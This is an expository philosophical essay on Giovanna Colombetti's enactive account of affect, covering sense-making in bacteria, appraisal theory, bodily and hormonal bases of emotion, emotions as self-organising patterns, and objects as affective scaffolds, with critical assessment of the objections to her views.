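# Giovanna Colombetti's enactive view of affect and whether machines could feel

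## Colombetti's work and her argument that all living things are affective

Giovanna Colombetti is a philosopher of mind and emotion at the University of Exeter. She argues that every living thing, even a bacterium, is affective, by which she means it is never indifferent to its own situation.

Colombetti studied philosophy in Florence, where she wrote a thesis on Gödel's incompleteness theorems and quantum mechanics in the debate over minds and computers. She then took a master's degree in cognitive science at Birmingham. For her final project there, she applied ATT-Meta, John Barnden's AI program for reasoning about what people think, to desires and emotions. According to her university profile, *Professor Giovanna Colombetti*, she took her doctorate at Sussex in 2004 under the philosopher Andy Clark. She held postdoctoral posts at York University in Canada, under Evan Thompson, and at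 Trento, and joined Exeter in 2007, where she is now a professor. From 2010 to 2014 she led "Emoting the Embodied Mind", a project funded by the European Research Council. Most of its ideas appear in her book *The Feeling Body* (2014). She was an editor-in-chief of the journal *Emotion Review* from January 2023 to December 2025. In *Giovanna Colombetti's publications*, she lists a second monograph, *The Affective Power of Things*, as "in slow progress".

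### From self-production to sense-making

Colombetti is an enactivist. Enactivists hold that a mind arises from a whole living organism acting in its environment, not from a brain alone. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced the term in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism*, they were arguing against the standard view in cognitive science, that a mind takes in information about an independent world, represents it internally and computes with the representations. Several theories now go by the name. Colombetti belongs with those who start from biology and think that life and mind are continuous, so that the concepts needed to explain how a cell stays alive are also needed to explain a mind. In *From the Embodied Mind to Incorporated Objects*, an interview with the Finnish philosophy magazine niin & näin, she says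 outright that on the enactive view, life is sufficient for mind.

The theory begins with autopoiesis, or self-production, which Varela and the biologist Humberto Maturana developed as a concept in the 1970s. The standard example is a living cell. Chemical reactions inside the cell produce its membrane, and the membrane maintains the conditions the reactions need to continue. Thompson (2022), in *Could All Life Be Sentient?*, describes two conditions that such a system meets. Its network of processes regenerates itself, and in doing so it separates itself from its surroundings. The cell's organisation stays the same while matter constantly passes through it.

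In 2002 Varela and Andreas Weber concluded from this that a system that produces itself has a concern for its own continuation, and so has a point of view from which its surroundings are never neutral. Maturana and Varela had earlier excluded purposes from the theory. Colombetti takes up the 2002 proposal in *Enaction, sense-making and emotion* (2010). On her reading, meaning arises within the organism and for the organism, but depends on how the organism and its environment interact.

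Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, adaptivity, teleology, agency*, argued that self-production alone does not explain how some survivable conditions can be better for an organism than others. Self-production is all or nothing, because the network either keeps going or falls apart. Enactivists often illustrate the problem with a bacterium in water where the sugar concentration rises in one direction. The bacterium swims straight while it detects the concentration rising. When the concentration drops, it tumbles at random until it finds a direction in which the sugar increases again. If the bacterium were only a self-producing system, sugar would be good for it and the lack of sugar bad, but it would have no basis for ranking two places that both kept it alive.

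Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity, a system's capacity to monitor and regulate itself in relation to the limits within which it can survive. For an adaptive bacterium, one concentration is good, a higher one is better and a third is too low. Colombetti infers that the organism has preferences as well as an interest in survival. Requiring adaptivity also excludes some artificial chemical systems that meet the original definition of autopoiesis. Thompson points to systems that consist of little more than a membrane that catalyses its own production. They have no metabolism and do nothing that looks like seeking or avoiding. Enactivists now generally define a living individual as a system that is both self-producing and adaptive.

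These processes take place in precarious conditions, which means that they would run down without the rest of the system to sustain them. A metabolic process taken out of the cell tends to stop, even if the physical circumstances are otherwise the same. The organism therefore has to keep regulating itself, and as a result it relates to its surroundings as good or bad for itself. Enactivists call this sense-making. Sucrose, for example, is food only in relation to something with a metabolism, although the molecule is the same whether or not bacteria are present. Enactivists use the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word *Umwelt* for an environment in this sense, the world as it is for a particular kind of creature.

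### The argument for affectivity

Colombetti words her argument differently in different places. Put together from the 2010 chapter, the interview and a short essay of 2014, *The Enactive Approach To Emotions*, it goes roughly like this:

1. A living system has to keep producing and maintaining itself, or it disintegrates.
2. Its surroundings can help or harm it, so they matter to it.
3. To relate to one's surroundings as better or worse for oneself is sense-making, and sense-making is the basic form of cognition.
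4. An organism that relates in this way to what matters to it is not indifferent.
5. To be affective is to be non-indifferent. So all cognition is affective, and every living thing, because it cognises, is affective.

The last two steps follow almost from the definitions, and in the interview Colombetti calls the thought "really quite simple". A single act is cognitive because the organism distinguishes between itself and what is not itself, and affective because it does so out of its own needs. The argument depends mostly on the second and third steps. A critic could grant that sugar keeps the bacterium going but deny that sugar matters *to* the bacterium, or grant both and deny that swimming up a gradient should count as cognition. The second disagreement is partly about how to use the word "cognition", but whether anything matters to a bacterium is a substantive question, and the main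 objections return to it.

In 2010 Colombetti also gave another argument for this conclusion. The neuroscientists Antonio Damasio and Jaak Panksepp describe emotion as a process through which an organism regulates itself and gains values and motives for action. Weber, Varela and Di Paolo describe sense-making in much the same terms, though Colombetti acknowledges that they don't mention emotion. She concludes that the two descriptions fit one process, and that there is "no room for emotionless cognition". This argument seems the weaker one, because Panksepp's account concerns specific neural and hormonal mechanisms, and anyone who applies it to a bacterium has to leave out a good part of it. In *Enactive affectivity, extended* (2015) she argues directly from sense-making to the affective character of cognition.

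Colombetti's conclusion concerns affectivity, the standing condition of caring about one's existence and activities, rather than emotions and moods, which are episodes that come and go. She thinks that emotions and moods depend on affectivity, because nothing could move a being that was indifferent to everything. A person in no particular emotion or mood is still in an affective state. In *The Feeling Body*, Colombetti calls the most basic form "primordial affectivity". Seniuk (2015), in a review, characterises it as a striving towards the world that all organisms share, and Metapsychology's *The Feeling Body*, another review, places it prior to any sort of consciousness. Colombetti says in the interview that humans and the simplest organisms share only the fact that they are precarious systems that maintain their own organisation. She does not think that people have a layer of bacterial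 sense-making with human abilities on top.

Colombetti's statements about which organisms have emotions do not quite agree. In 2010 she wrote that attributing values and preferences to the simplest organisms does not imply that all living systems have fear, anger or happiness. In the 2014 essay she argues against the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who holds that emotional episodes require concepts and usually language, and she adds in a parenthesis that "even very simple organisms can be said to have emotions". The two statements could perhaps be reconciled, since she treats an emotion in the essay as a self-organising pattern of the whole organism, and a simple organism might have patterns of its own that are nothing like human fear. But her examples there are fear, anger, happiness and shame, which she describes as patterns that draw together neural, muscular and other bodily processes,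 and a bacterium lacks most of these. She also does not say how simple an organism she means by "very simple". The 2010 caution fits the rest of her theory better, since the theory gives affectivity to all life without settling which organisms have emotions.

### Whether an affective organism must feel

Many readers will hear "affective" and assume that the organism feels something. Thompson, who supervised Colombetti at York and did as much as anyone to build the theory she uses, examined that assumption in his 2022 paper. By sentience he means the capacity to feel, where part of what makes something a feeling is that it is pleasant, unpleasant or perhaps neutral. He takes the name "biopsychism", for the view that all organisms are sentient, from the nineteenth-century biologist Ernst Haeckel. An enactivist who wanted to defend it, Thompson suggests, would argue along these lines:

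1. Autonomy plus adaptivity is enough for sense-making. (An autonomous system is a network of processes that enable one another, in precarious conditions.)
2. Autopoiesis plus adaptivity is enough for being a living individual, and is the minimal molecular case of adaptive autonomy and sense-making.
3. Sense-making implies motivation, which arises from feeling attracted or repulsed, and affect, the positive or negative valence that goes with it.
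4. So sense-making requires motivation and affect.
5. So adaptive autopoiesis, and adaptive autonomy in general, is enough for motivation and affect, and hence for sentience.

Thompson treats the first two premises as working principles of the enactive approach. He doubts premise 3, that sense-making implies felt motivation and affect. ("Affect" here means something felt, so the premise is stronger than anything in Colombetti's definition of affectivity.) He sees no contradiction in an organism that responds to what is good or bad for it but feels nothing. Inference to the best explanation does not support the premise either. As long as biologists can explain why bacteria swim towards nutrients without mentioning feeling, they gain nothing by adding it.

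Thompson makes the same point against Arthur Reber and František Baluška, who argue that all cells are sentient. They say that without sentience, bacteria would behave in fixed, reflex-like ways, and early organisms could not have coped with a changing environment. He asks why adaptivity without feeling could not provide the flexibility they needed. Reber and Baluška also appeal to anaesthetics, which make some single-celled organisms, such as paramecia, unresponsive, much as they do people. But anaesthetics affect responsiveness in many different ways, so a cell that stops responding has not necessarily lost any feeling.

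A further problem is what counts as an autonomous system. Thompson and Stapleton (2009) argued in *Making Sense of Sense-Making* that autonomy is the bridge from life to cognition, and that autopoiesis is only one way of being autonomous. The immune system and an insect colony may also be autonomous, although neither has a single boundary like a cell membrane. Yet hardly anyone thinks that an ant colony is a subject with feelings of its own. So if all organisms feel, something beyond autonomy and sense-making must explain why. Thompson does not direct this argument at Colombetti, but it seems to be a problem for her too. If sense-making is enough for affectivity, and a colony can regulate itself adaptively, she has to either accept that the colony is affective or say what an organism has that the colony lacks.

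Thompson considers both the case for restricting sentience to animals and the case for extending it to all living things inconclusive. In *Mind in Life* (2007), he leaned towards restricting it to animals with nervous systems and gave three reasons, none of which he still finds compelling. Some theorists trace feeling to the electrical excitability of neurons, but amoebae, bacteria and plant cells are electrically excitable too. Others note that people evaluate stimuli and coordinate their movements without being conscious of doing so. Thompson replies that these processes take place within a conscious creature, so one cannot infer from them that a bacterium's whole activity is unconscious. He thinks it is legitimate to assume that sense-making involves feeling, provided that the assumption turns out to generate good models and experiments.

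This does not refute Colombetti's conclusion, because she attributes affectivity to all organisms and does not need to attribute feeling to them. But her wording sometimes comes close to attributing feeling too. In the interview she says that enactivism is compatible with Damasio's idea of a minimal self, on which even simple organisms have an implicit sense of being in the world and of things being meaningful for them. It is hard to say how such a sense would differ from a faint feeling. Her example is a tick that drops onto a passing dog, but a tick has a nervous system, so the example does not help with bacteria. If she leaves feeling out altogether, she has the different problem of explaining what "sugar matters to the bacterium" adds to "sugar keeps the bacterium alive".

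### Whether a bacterium has a point of view

One answer comes from phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience. Hans Jonas, on whom Weber, Varela and Thompson all draw, held that only living beings can know life. He imagined a God who was a perfect mathematician but had no body. This God could follow every molecule in a cell and still miss that an organism with needs was there. People can recognize the organism because they are alive and know need from their own experience.

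Thompson uses this to argue for biopsychism. He says we can recognise something as a living being only by drawing on our own experience of being alive. Because that experience includes feeling, we have grounds for attributing feeling to all living things. He acknowledges that his argument concerns how we understand life and does not show whether a swimming bacterium feels anything. This is a serious limit, since the way we have to think about an organism may not be evidence of what goes on in it.

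Juan Diego Bogotá's *Life, sense-making, and subjectivity* (2024) offers a more careful version. Bogotá, who has written papers with Colombetti and thanks her for comments on this one, thinks that enactivists have conflated an operational characterisation of sense-making, as adaptive behaviour under norms of survival, with a phenomenological one, as the organism's concerned perspective, from which things have significance. If enactivists keep only the operational characterisation, he argues, they are left with selective responsiveness to the environment and lose their grounds for calling it cognition.

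Bogotá also objects to the order of Jonas's reasoning. Jonas first describes metabolism in terms of need and concern, then concludes that only the living can recognise life, but he needed that conclusion to justify the description. Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, began instead with the biologist, who recognises other organisms as alive through a kind of empathy rooted in her own life, before she has any theory about them. On this basis, Bogotá calls organisms subjects "in the broadest of senses", which does not require them to be aware of anything. Glucose, for example, has significance only in relation to the bacterium.

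This defence probably suits Colombetti best, because it explains "matters to it" without appealing to feeling. She also calls sense-making "primarily a phenomenological notion", and says that we have to posit a perspective on the side of the bacterium to understand what it does. The defence will not persuade readers who doubt that phenomenology applies to bacteria. They will see the concerned perspective as a human projection, a charge that Bogotá mentions but does not try to answer directly.

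Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, also challenge the idea of a perspective, and accuse enactivists of inconsistency. Enactivists describe perception and movement as a closed loop. What a bacterium senses depends on how it moves, and how it moves depends on what it senses, so any choice of where the process starts or ends is arbitrary. But enactivists also say that the organism is directed at its world, and Villalobos and Ward point out that a closed loop has no direction. An observer can divide the loop into organism and environment and describe one as directed at the other, but the loop's dynamics give no reason to divide it that way. Maturana accepted this consequence and held that the distinction between inside and outside exists only for an observer, not for the living system.

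An enactivist might answer that the bacterium is selective, since it responds to sugar and ignores many other things. Villalobos and Ward reply that a candle flame is selective too. It depends on oxygen and is unaffected by argon, yet nobody concludes that it values oxygen. They allow that a closed loop and selectivity might be enough in combination, but then enactivists would need to explain why the two produce a purpose together when neither does alone.

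The objection counts against Weber and Varela's quick move from self-production to concern. It does less damage to the version Colombetti relies on, because Villalobos and Ward mention adaptivity and sense-making only to set them aside. Adaptivity gives the loop something like a direction. Some states are closer to breakdown than others, and the bacterium changes how it swims accordingly, whereas a flame that is short of oxygen burns lower and does nothing to reach better air. Colombetti needs some such difference because she holds that non-living things do not strive to maintain themselves. But one can describe adaptive behaviour entirely in terms of mechanisms, as Bogotá concedes, without mentioning a perspective. Adaptivity explains how a bacterium steers towards conditions in which it survives, but Colombetti still has to rely on phenomenology to claim that its survival matters to it.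 Villalobos and Ward allow that the enactive attitude to life may have some justification other than the closed loop.

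## Emotions, appraisal, valence and moods as activities of the whole body

If organisms make sense of their surroundings by regulating themselves as wholes, it would be odd for humans to do so with a separate judging faculty in the head. In much of her early work, Colombetti argued against the many psychologists who explain human emotion in roughly this way.

### Appraisal theory and the adrenaline experiment

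In 1960 the psychologist Magda Arnold introduced the notion of appraisal, a person's evaluation of a situation, for instance as dangerous or insulting. Arnold thought that the leading theories of her time left this out. William James had held in 1884 that an emotion is the feeling of one's own bodily changes, and later theorists had equated emotions with levels of bodily energy or with tendencies to behave in certain ways. She complained that none of these theories could explain why the same situation produces different emotions in different people. Richard Lazarus took the idea further in 1966, arguing that appraisal is a cognitive process that is both necessary and sufficient for emotion. In his theory, bodily arousal, such as changes in the heart, gut and muscles, is a consequence of emotion, but emotion can occur without it.

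Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer gave arousal a larger role, arguing in 1962 that an emotion needs both arousal and a thought about what caused it. But they took arousal to be a general excitation that determines only how strong the emotion is. In their view, whether a racing heart amounts to fear, anger or joy depends on how the person interprets it.

To test this, they injected male students with adrenaline or a placebo and told them it was a vitamin. They told some of the students on adrenaline what effects to expect, left others uninformed, and misled the rest. Each student then spent time with an accomplice of the experimenters, who acted either euphoric or angry. Schachter and Singer expected students with unexplained arousal to feel the accomplice's emotion, and students who knew why their hearts were racing to feel little. As expected, the informed students did not label their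 arousal as an emotion. The comparison with the placebo gave much weaker evidence. Students on adrenaline were somewhat more euphoric or angry than students on the placebo, but Schachter, writing with Ladd Wheeler in the same year, described these differences as borderline significant at best.

In a follow-up to Schachter and Singer's experiment, Schachter and Wheeler gave people adrenaline, a placebo or a sedative and showed them a funny film. Observers rated the adrenaline group as more amused than the placebo group, but the difference was not significant. *Schachter and Singer 1962 the experiment that never happened* (Replication Index, 2019) examines this follow-up and concludes that the theory never had empirical support. Later experimenters could not reproduce Schachter and Singer's 1962 results either, according to *Schachter and Singer (1962)*, an online note to Lisa Feldman Barrett's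 book *How Emotions Are Made*.

Colombetti mentions the criticism of the experiment only briefly, because she is arguing against an assumption that outlasted the experiment. She calls this assumption "corporeal impersonalism", the idea that the body outside the brain contributes nothing to a person's understanding of a situation until cognition interprets it. She cites two studies from 1979 as evidence against it, by Gary Marshall and Philip Zimbardo and by Christina Maslach, in which people tended to experience unexplained arousal as unpleasant rather than neutral. She also cites Rainer Reisenzein's 1983 review, which lists several studies where people knew exactly what had aroused them and still reported genuine emotions. In everyday life, too, someone who knows that alcohol is making them euphoric doesn't become less euphoric. Colombetti sometimes wakes up depressed and stays depressed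 even though she knows that the cause is hormonal.

These findings count against Schachter and Singer, but they support Colombetti's view less than she suggests. Unexplained arousal might be unpleasant because people find it worrying when their heart pounds for no reason, and to find something worrying is to appraise it. Reisenzein also concluded that feedback from the body is not necessary for emotional experience and at most intensifies it. Reisenzein and Stephan (2014), in *More on James and the Physical Basis of Emotion*, call James's central claim, that emotions are bodily feelings, "very likely false". Colombetti does not hold exactly James's view, but hers does require the body to do more than intensify emotional experience.

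### Arousal as part of appraising

Colombetti's objection from experience uses the example of a job interview. The candidate is sweating, shaking and short of breath, but she is attending to the questions, not to her body. According to Lazarus, she first judges the interview to be threatening and then her body reacts. Colombetti thinks this misdescribes the experience. The candidate experiences the interview as threatening *through* the state of her body, and the questions are, in Colombetti's words, "felt in my heartbeat". When a person experiences other things through their body in this way, phenomenologists call it the lived body. Someone typing, for example, feels the smoothness of the keys and is aware of their fingers only as what they feel the keys with. Colombetti extends the idea from perception to emotion.

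Colombetti's objection from physiology relies on two neuroscientific models. Marc Lewis argued in 2005 that the systems for appraisal and for arousal largely overlap. The amygdala, for example, takes part in both, and the anterior cingulate cortex contributes to planning and attention as well as to emotional experience. Walter Freeman described the amygdala, perception and action as continuously modulating one another, with none controlling the others. Colombetti asks why, if the systems overlap this much, only some of them should count as evaluating while the rest merely react.

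Colombetti and Evan Thompson (2008) argue instead that bodily arousal is part of appraisal. They compare this with the enactive view of perception, on which moving one's eyes and head is part of seeing, not just a means to it. Appraisal and emotion, they say, likewise form one state, rather than the appraisal coming first and producing the emotion. Every constituent of the appraisal is also a constituent of the emotion. In an abstract for the University of Edinburgh's *Emotions in the body and world*, Colombetti describes the cognitive aspects of emotion as embodied and the bodily aspects as cognitive.

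I think the evidence so far shows that the body influences appraisal, but not that it is part of appraisal. Most of the overlap that Lewis describes is between systems inside the brain. That is evidence against placing cognition in one brain region and emotion in another, but it tells us little about the role of the heart or the gut. Lewis also kept appraisal and emotion apart as psychological functions, and Colombetti and Thompson have to set that part of his view aside. The job interview example doesn't settle the question either, because a person might be unable to tell her evaluation from her pounding heart even if separate processes underlie them.

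A harder case for Colombetti and Thompson is that people with spinal cord injuries still have emotions, although their brains receive much less information from the body. Colombetti and Thompson reply that these people's feelings tend to be weaker the higher the injury, and that signals still reach the brain through the vagus nerve, the facial nerves and the bloodstream. They say much the same about locked-in syndrome, in which a person is conscious but can move only their eyes. The replies are fair, but someone who thinks the body merely influences emotion would also expect weaker feelings.

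Colombetti and Thompson's discussion of Stuart Valins's 1966 experiment is less convincing. Valins showed men pictures from *Playboy* while playing a recording that they believed was their own heartbeat. The men preferred the pictures that he had paired with a faster beat, and Valins concluded that believing one is aroused is enough for a feeling. Colombetti and Thompson point out, as Valins had, that the recording may have changed the men's actual arousal. But they add that even if it hadn't, the feeling would be embodied, because the men heard the sound with their bodies. If hearing something is enough to make a feeling embodied, it's hard to imagine a feeling that would count against the theory.

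### Stress and the case against the brain alone

Colombetti returned to the problem with better physiology in *Are emotional states based in the brain?* (2019), written with her Exeter colleague Eder Zavala, who works on biomedical modelling. They distinguish two claims. The "brain-sufficient" claim is that brain processes alone make up an emotional state. The weaker "brain-master" claim is that the body is part of the state, but the brain starts and controls what the body does. Their main example is stress, by which they mean the condition of being stressed, whether or not the person feels it.

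When something stressful happens, the hypothalamus, a region of the brain, releases hormones that act on the pituitary gland. The pituitary releases another hormone into the blood, which makes the adrenal glands above the kidneys produce glucocorticoids such as cortisol. Glucocorticoids prepare the body to cope, and they also act on the pituitary and the hypothalamus to reduce further glucocorticoid production. In chronic stress, they alter the structure of parts of the brain.

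The timing of hormone release is the most interesting evidence against the brain-master view, on which the brain gives the orders and the body sends back reports. Glucocorticoid levels rise and fall about once an hour. Mathematical models predicted that the pituitary and adrenal glands could together produce this rhythm, which physiologists had suspected was set by the hypothalamus. In animal experiments, the rhythm continued when researchers blocked the pulses from the brain. The rhythm also affects behaviour. Rats responded more strongly to a sudden noise when their hormone levels were rising than when they were falling, and male rats were more aggressive towards an intruder in the rising phase.

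Colombetti and Zavala add examples from the immune system and the gut. During inflammation, immune cells release molecules that affect the brain and seem to contribute to low mood and fatigue, and in a few studies anti-inflammatory drugs relieved depressive symptoms. Mice raised without gut bacteria produced unusually high levels of glucocorticoids under stress, and giving them particular strains changed this response. Colombetti and Zavala acknowledge serious criticism of the methods used in research on gut bacteria, and they don't want to replace the brain with the gut as the organ in charge.

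The hormone evidence makes the brain-master view hard to defend, at least for stress. The brain-sufficient view is harder to refute, because its defenders can always say that hormones are causes and effects of a state in the brain. Colombetti and Zavala concede that this is "still a possible metaphysical option", but think it fits badly with how physiologists explain stress. They compare it to claiming that digestion happens only in the stomach, when enzymes in the mouth have already started to break down the food.

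The comparison works if stress is the organism's way of coping with a threat, because the adrenal glands do some of the coping. It works less well if stress is a feeling, and Colombetti and Zavala explicitly set feelings aside. They argue well that some emotional conditions include bodily processes, but they draw no conclusion about where the feeling of being stressed is.

A critic might also object that stress, depression and anxiety are moods or mood disorders, so emotions such as anger and fear could still be in the brain alone. Colombetti and Zavala answer that moods lower the threshold for emotions, so a stressed person gets angry more easily. Locating the brief episode of anger in the brain alone leaves out the bodily conditions that helped cause it. This reply is reasonable, but here again the body could be a cause of the emotion rather than part of it.

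### Emotional episodes as self-organising patterns

Colombetti appeals to self-organisation, rather than an appraisal in the head, to explain why a frightened person's face, heart, muscles and attention change together. In a flock of birds, no bird directs the others, and the shape of the flock results from how each bird responds to its neighbours. She thinks an emotional episode is a pattern of this kind in the whole organism.

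Lewis's model outlines how this could happen over seconds or minutes. A disturbance interrupts what a person is doing. Small changes in arousal, attention and interpretation then amplify one another through positive feedback, until negative feedback steadies them in a new pattern, with a new readiness to act. In dynamical systems theory, an attractor is a pattern that a system tends to settle into. Colombetti calls the attractors for emotional episodes "emotion forms".

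She developed this account in *The Feeling Body* as an alternative to three theories:

- **Basic emotion theory**, which Paul Ekman made famous, holds that people everywhere share a small set of emotions, such as fear and anger. Each has an affect program, an evolved mechanism that contains the structure of the response, and cultural rules determine how much of it people show. Colombetti argues that researchers chose the list of basic emotions arbitrarily, and that nothing needs to store the pattern in advance if the parts of the organism can produce it by interacting.
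- **Klaus Scherer's component process model** treats an emotion as the synchronisation of five components: appraisal, bodily arousal, expression, action tendencies and feeling. Appraisal drives the others through a series of checks, for example on whether the event is new and whether it matters for one's goals. Colombetti's view is closest to this one, but she doesn't think that an organism needs the guidance of "an army of appraisal checks".
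- **Psychological constructionism**, the view of Barrett and James Russell, starts from a basic feeling that varies in pleasantness and arousal. Barrett holds that people make it into an emotion by categorising it with concepts. As Andrea Gherri (2017) explains in an Italian review of the book, Colombetti objects that animals and infants have emotional responses without such concepts. She does allow that language and culture affect which patterns form.

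Colombetti's account is meant to explain why emotions both vary and recur. Two episodes of anger can involve different muscles and changes in heart rate, depending on the context, but evolution and development limit the range of possible patterns. No emotion is a building block for the others. Some patterns occur in many cultures, and others only in certain contexts or even in one person.

Colombetti's account also covers moods, which last longer than emotional episodes and, on the usual view, are not about anything in particular. In *A Dynamic Expedition through the Affective Landscape*, a review of the book, Stapleton explains Colombetti's comparison of moods to climate and emotional episodes to weather. A climate makes some kinds of weather more likely than others, just as an irritable mood makes anger more likely than delight. Repeated emotional episodes can in turn alter a mood, as can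 other people and the surroundings. Colombetti has since argued that moods may include things outside the organism.

### Valence and mixed feelings

Psychologists commonly sort emotions by valence, their positive or negative character, and often treat it as a single scale from unpleasant to pleasant. Colombetti criticised this in a 2005 article, *Appraising Valence*, and summarised her argument in 2010. She argued that a scale whose ends exclude each other cannot represent mixed feelings, which people often have. A parent whose child leaves home may be both proud and sad, and the middle of the scale would describe indifference better than this mixture.

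Her theory offers an explanation of such mixtures. A bacterium has few ways of evaluating its surroundings, so attraction and repulsion may be enough to describe it, but a human being has many ways, and they can conflict. Colombetti's examples are a man who jumps away from a spider he judges harmless, and a woman who lights a cigarette while thinking she should quit. Colombetti attributes such behaviour, which philosophers usually call irrational, to several bodily appraisals that the organism has failed to bring into harmony, each with its own intelligible origin.

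In 2010 Colombetti left open whether psychologists should abandon valence or replace it with something with several dimensions. The case for abandoning it seems weak to me. Mixed feelings rule out a single scale on which feeling good excludes feeling bad, but a psychologist could measure positive and negative feeling separately and let both be high. Conflicts between two positive or two negative feelings would be harder to capture, as when someone is both afraid and ashamed. For these, the psychologist would probably want to know what is good or bad about the situation, and for which of the person's concerns.

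Besides valence, psychologists often use arousal as a dimension of affect. In *From physiology to experience*, Colombetti and Harrison distinguish physiological arousal from experienced arousal and argue that researchers define both too narrowly. A person can be physiologically aroused without feeling excited, so measuring one kind of arousal does not necessarily measure the other.

### How the body feels, and how to study it

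Some philosophers argue that some emotional experience must be non-bodily, because people often have emotions without noticing their bodies. Colombetti replies that this overlooks the different ways people can feel their bodies. According to Kerrin Jacobs's review in Metapsychology, Colombetti distinguishes these ways by how much the body stands out and whether the experience is about the body.

If the interview candidate notices that her hands are shaking, her body stands out and is the object of her attention. If she is only dimly aware of her hands while she listens, they are still an object of her attention, but at its edge. In a background bodily feeling, she experiences the questions as threatening through her body, which is not an object of her attention at all. A foreground bodily feeling is the least obvious case, because the body is at the front of awareness without being what the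 experience is about. Colombetti gives the example of dancers, who are vividly aware of their bodies while absorbed in performing.

Because her account includes background feelings, Colombetti can say that all emotional experience is bodily, even when the person would report feeling nothing in their body. This claim is hard to check just by asking people, so she proposes a method called "neuro-physio-phenomenology", which extends Varela's programme for combining neuroscience with careful descriptions of experience. Participants learn to observe and describe their emotions in detail, with an interviewer's help, while researchers record brain activity and other bodily measures such as heart rate and muscle tension. The descriptions help researchers interpret the recordings, which can in turn prompt participants to refine their descriptions.

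Craig DeLancey, who reviewed *The Feeling Body* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, thinks the method is worth trying but worries about bias. Colombetti wants the interviewer to have a list of questions but not to have to follow it strictly. DeLancey points out that an interviewer could then, without realising it, encourage answers that support the hypothesis and drop questions that don't. Colombetti requires other people to validate the reports, but this won't help much if they share the interviewer's expectations. DeLancey suggests using interviewers and participants who don't know the hypothesis. Nothing in Colombetti's method seems to rule this out, and I think she should accept it.

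### What the reviewers objected to

DeLancey called Colombetti's treatment of appraisal "highly plausible". His main complaint is that he cannot think of a test that would distinguish her account of emotional episodes from basic emotion theory. He suspects that defenders of basic emotions would happily accept everything she says about such episodes. By contrast, enactivists about vision predicted that if seeing is a way of interacting with the environment, touch or hearing should become somewhat like sight when it interacts with the environment in the same way. Gherri also fears that Colombetti's theory will not lead to productive research, and adds that if every episode is its own pattern, psychologists can no longer group episodes into families.

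Colombetti can answer the point about families. She says that emotional forms are recurrent and distinguishable, so different episodes of anger can belong together because they settle into similar patterns. She has less to say about predictions, but her account does suggest some. If an affect program or a series of checks directs the episode, bodily changes should mostly follow the program or checks. If the episode organises itself, a bodily change should sometimes come first and shape the interpretation, as when Colombetti wakes up feeling bad and only then remembers a fight with her housemate. Experimenters could also interfere with bodily feedback partway through an episode and see whether the rest of the pattern changes. A basic emotion theorist could probably accommodate some feedback, so such experiments would do more to test how much the body matters than to decide between the theories.

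Stapleton is sympathetic to enactivism but thinks Colombetti dismissed constructionism too quickly, partly because Colombetti dealt with early versions. Barrett and Russell later published a collection with a wider range of views, some of which may give biology a larger role. Stapleton also finds a gap between what she calls structural and phenomenal depth. She suspects that readers who don't already believe life and mind are continuous will not see how primordial affectivity, which need not be felt, leads to emotions that people feel. Stapleton doesn't consider this a deep criticism, because everyone has trouble explaining consciousness and little else in the book depends on it. The gap matters more to anyone who wants to know which affective organisms feel anything.

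Seniuk objects that Colombetti never makes clear how an emotion relates to the feeling of it. He also objects that she neglects Maurice Merleau-Ponty, whose account of how the body understands a situation without any mental act would have helped her. Her papers with Thompson and Zavala partly answer the first objection. With Thompson, she describes feelings as features that emerge from the whole organism during an emotional episode, rather than as one component among others. With Zavala, she accepts that a person can be in an emotional state without feeling it. An emotion, then, is a pattern of the organism that the organism may or may not feel. But she doesn't explain why someone feels some of these patterns and not others.

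## How objects, technologies and other people take part in feeling

An emotion that involves the whole organism might also involve things outside it. People play music to cheer themselves up, keep the clothes of someone who has died, and phone friends who make them laugh. Since about 2014, Colombetti has written a good deal about what such objects and people contribute to feelings.

Colombetti's claims differ in strength, and an example from *Extending the extended mind* (Colombetti and Roberts, 2014) helps to show how. A jazz saxophonist who is grieving for her best friend improvises. Her sadness affects what she plays, and the sound and movements of playing affect her sadness, which affects what she plays next.

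If a grieving saxophonist relies on playing to bring about, sustain or change how she feels, the saxophone is an affective scaffold. A record could be one too. Her grief could still be entirely inside her even if she relies on a scaffold. If she experiences the saxophone as part of her own body while she plays, rather than as an object she is holding, she has incorporated it. Her grief is extended if the saxophone is part of the physical process that makes up the grief, as her heart and brain are. Incorporation does not establish extension, because a gambler can feel that a slot machine is part of him and be wrong. An implant that regulates someone's heart could be part of their fear without their ever noticing it, so extension does not require incorporation either.

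### Objects that support feelings

The idea of a scaffold comes from the philosopher Kim Sterelny. Beavers build dams, which change how beavers live, and Sterelny thinks that people similarly furnish their surroundings with maps, calendars and notations that help them think. In *Scaffoldings of the affective mind*, Colombetti and Krueger (2015) apply this idea to feelings, arguing that people build "affective niches", often out of habit and without intending to.

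Sterelny compares scaffolds by how much people trust them, how closely people have adapted them to themselves, and how many people share them. When Colombetti and Krueger apply trust to feelings, it means expecting something to have a certain effect, as with a song, rather than expecting it to be accurate, as with a map. This trust ranges from low, as with an occasional holiday that lifts someone's mood, to high, as in addiction. They quote the pianist Cristina Ortiz, who said "it would be my death" if somebody took her piano away.

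Ortiz's piano also shows how a scaffold can become individual to its user. Over years of practice, a musician's body adapts to an instrument, and she learns to express and explore her feelings with it. Colombetti and Krueger distinguish three ways in which she or anyone else might then experience an object as part of themselves:

- A person may stop noticing the object at all. Some gamblers describe a state in which the machine "isn't even really there".
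- The object may become part of how a person thinks they look to others, as a smart suit does. One woman in a French study by the sociologist Jean-Claude Kaufmann chose her handbag to complete her silhouette.
- A musician remains aware of her instrument, because she has to attend to how she is playing, but she is aware of it as part of her performing body. A blind person's cane is different, since its user perceives the ground through it.

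Colombetti and Krueger take no position on whether any scaffold is literally part of a mind, because they think the dispute rests on conflicting intuitions and has reached a deadlock. They conclude that psychologists who explain emotions only by mechanisms inside the person, such as appraisals, leave out much of what people do to produce their feelings. A defender of appraisal theory could accept this, since a feeling can depend both on the song a person chose and on how they appraise their situation.

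Colombetti (2020), in *Emoting the Situated Mind*, classifies the objects involved in feeling by how they work. She adapts Richard Heersmink's scheme for tools that aid thinking, which draws on Charles Sanders Peirce's theory of signs.

| Kind of scaffold | How it affects the person | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Iconic | It resembles something else | A picture of a loved one |
| Indexical | It has a causal connection with something else | A scarf that a grandmother knitted |
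| Symbolic | It refers to something by convention | A wedding ring |
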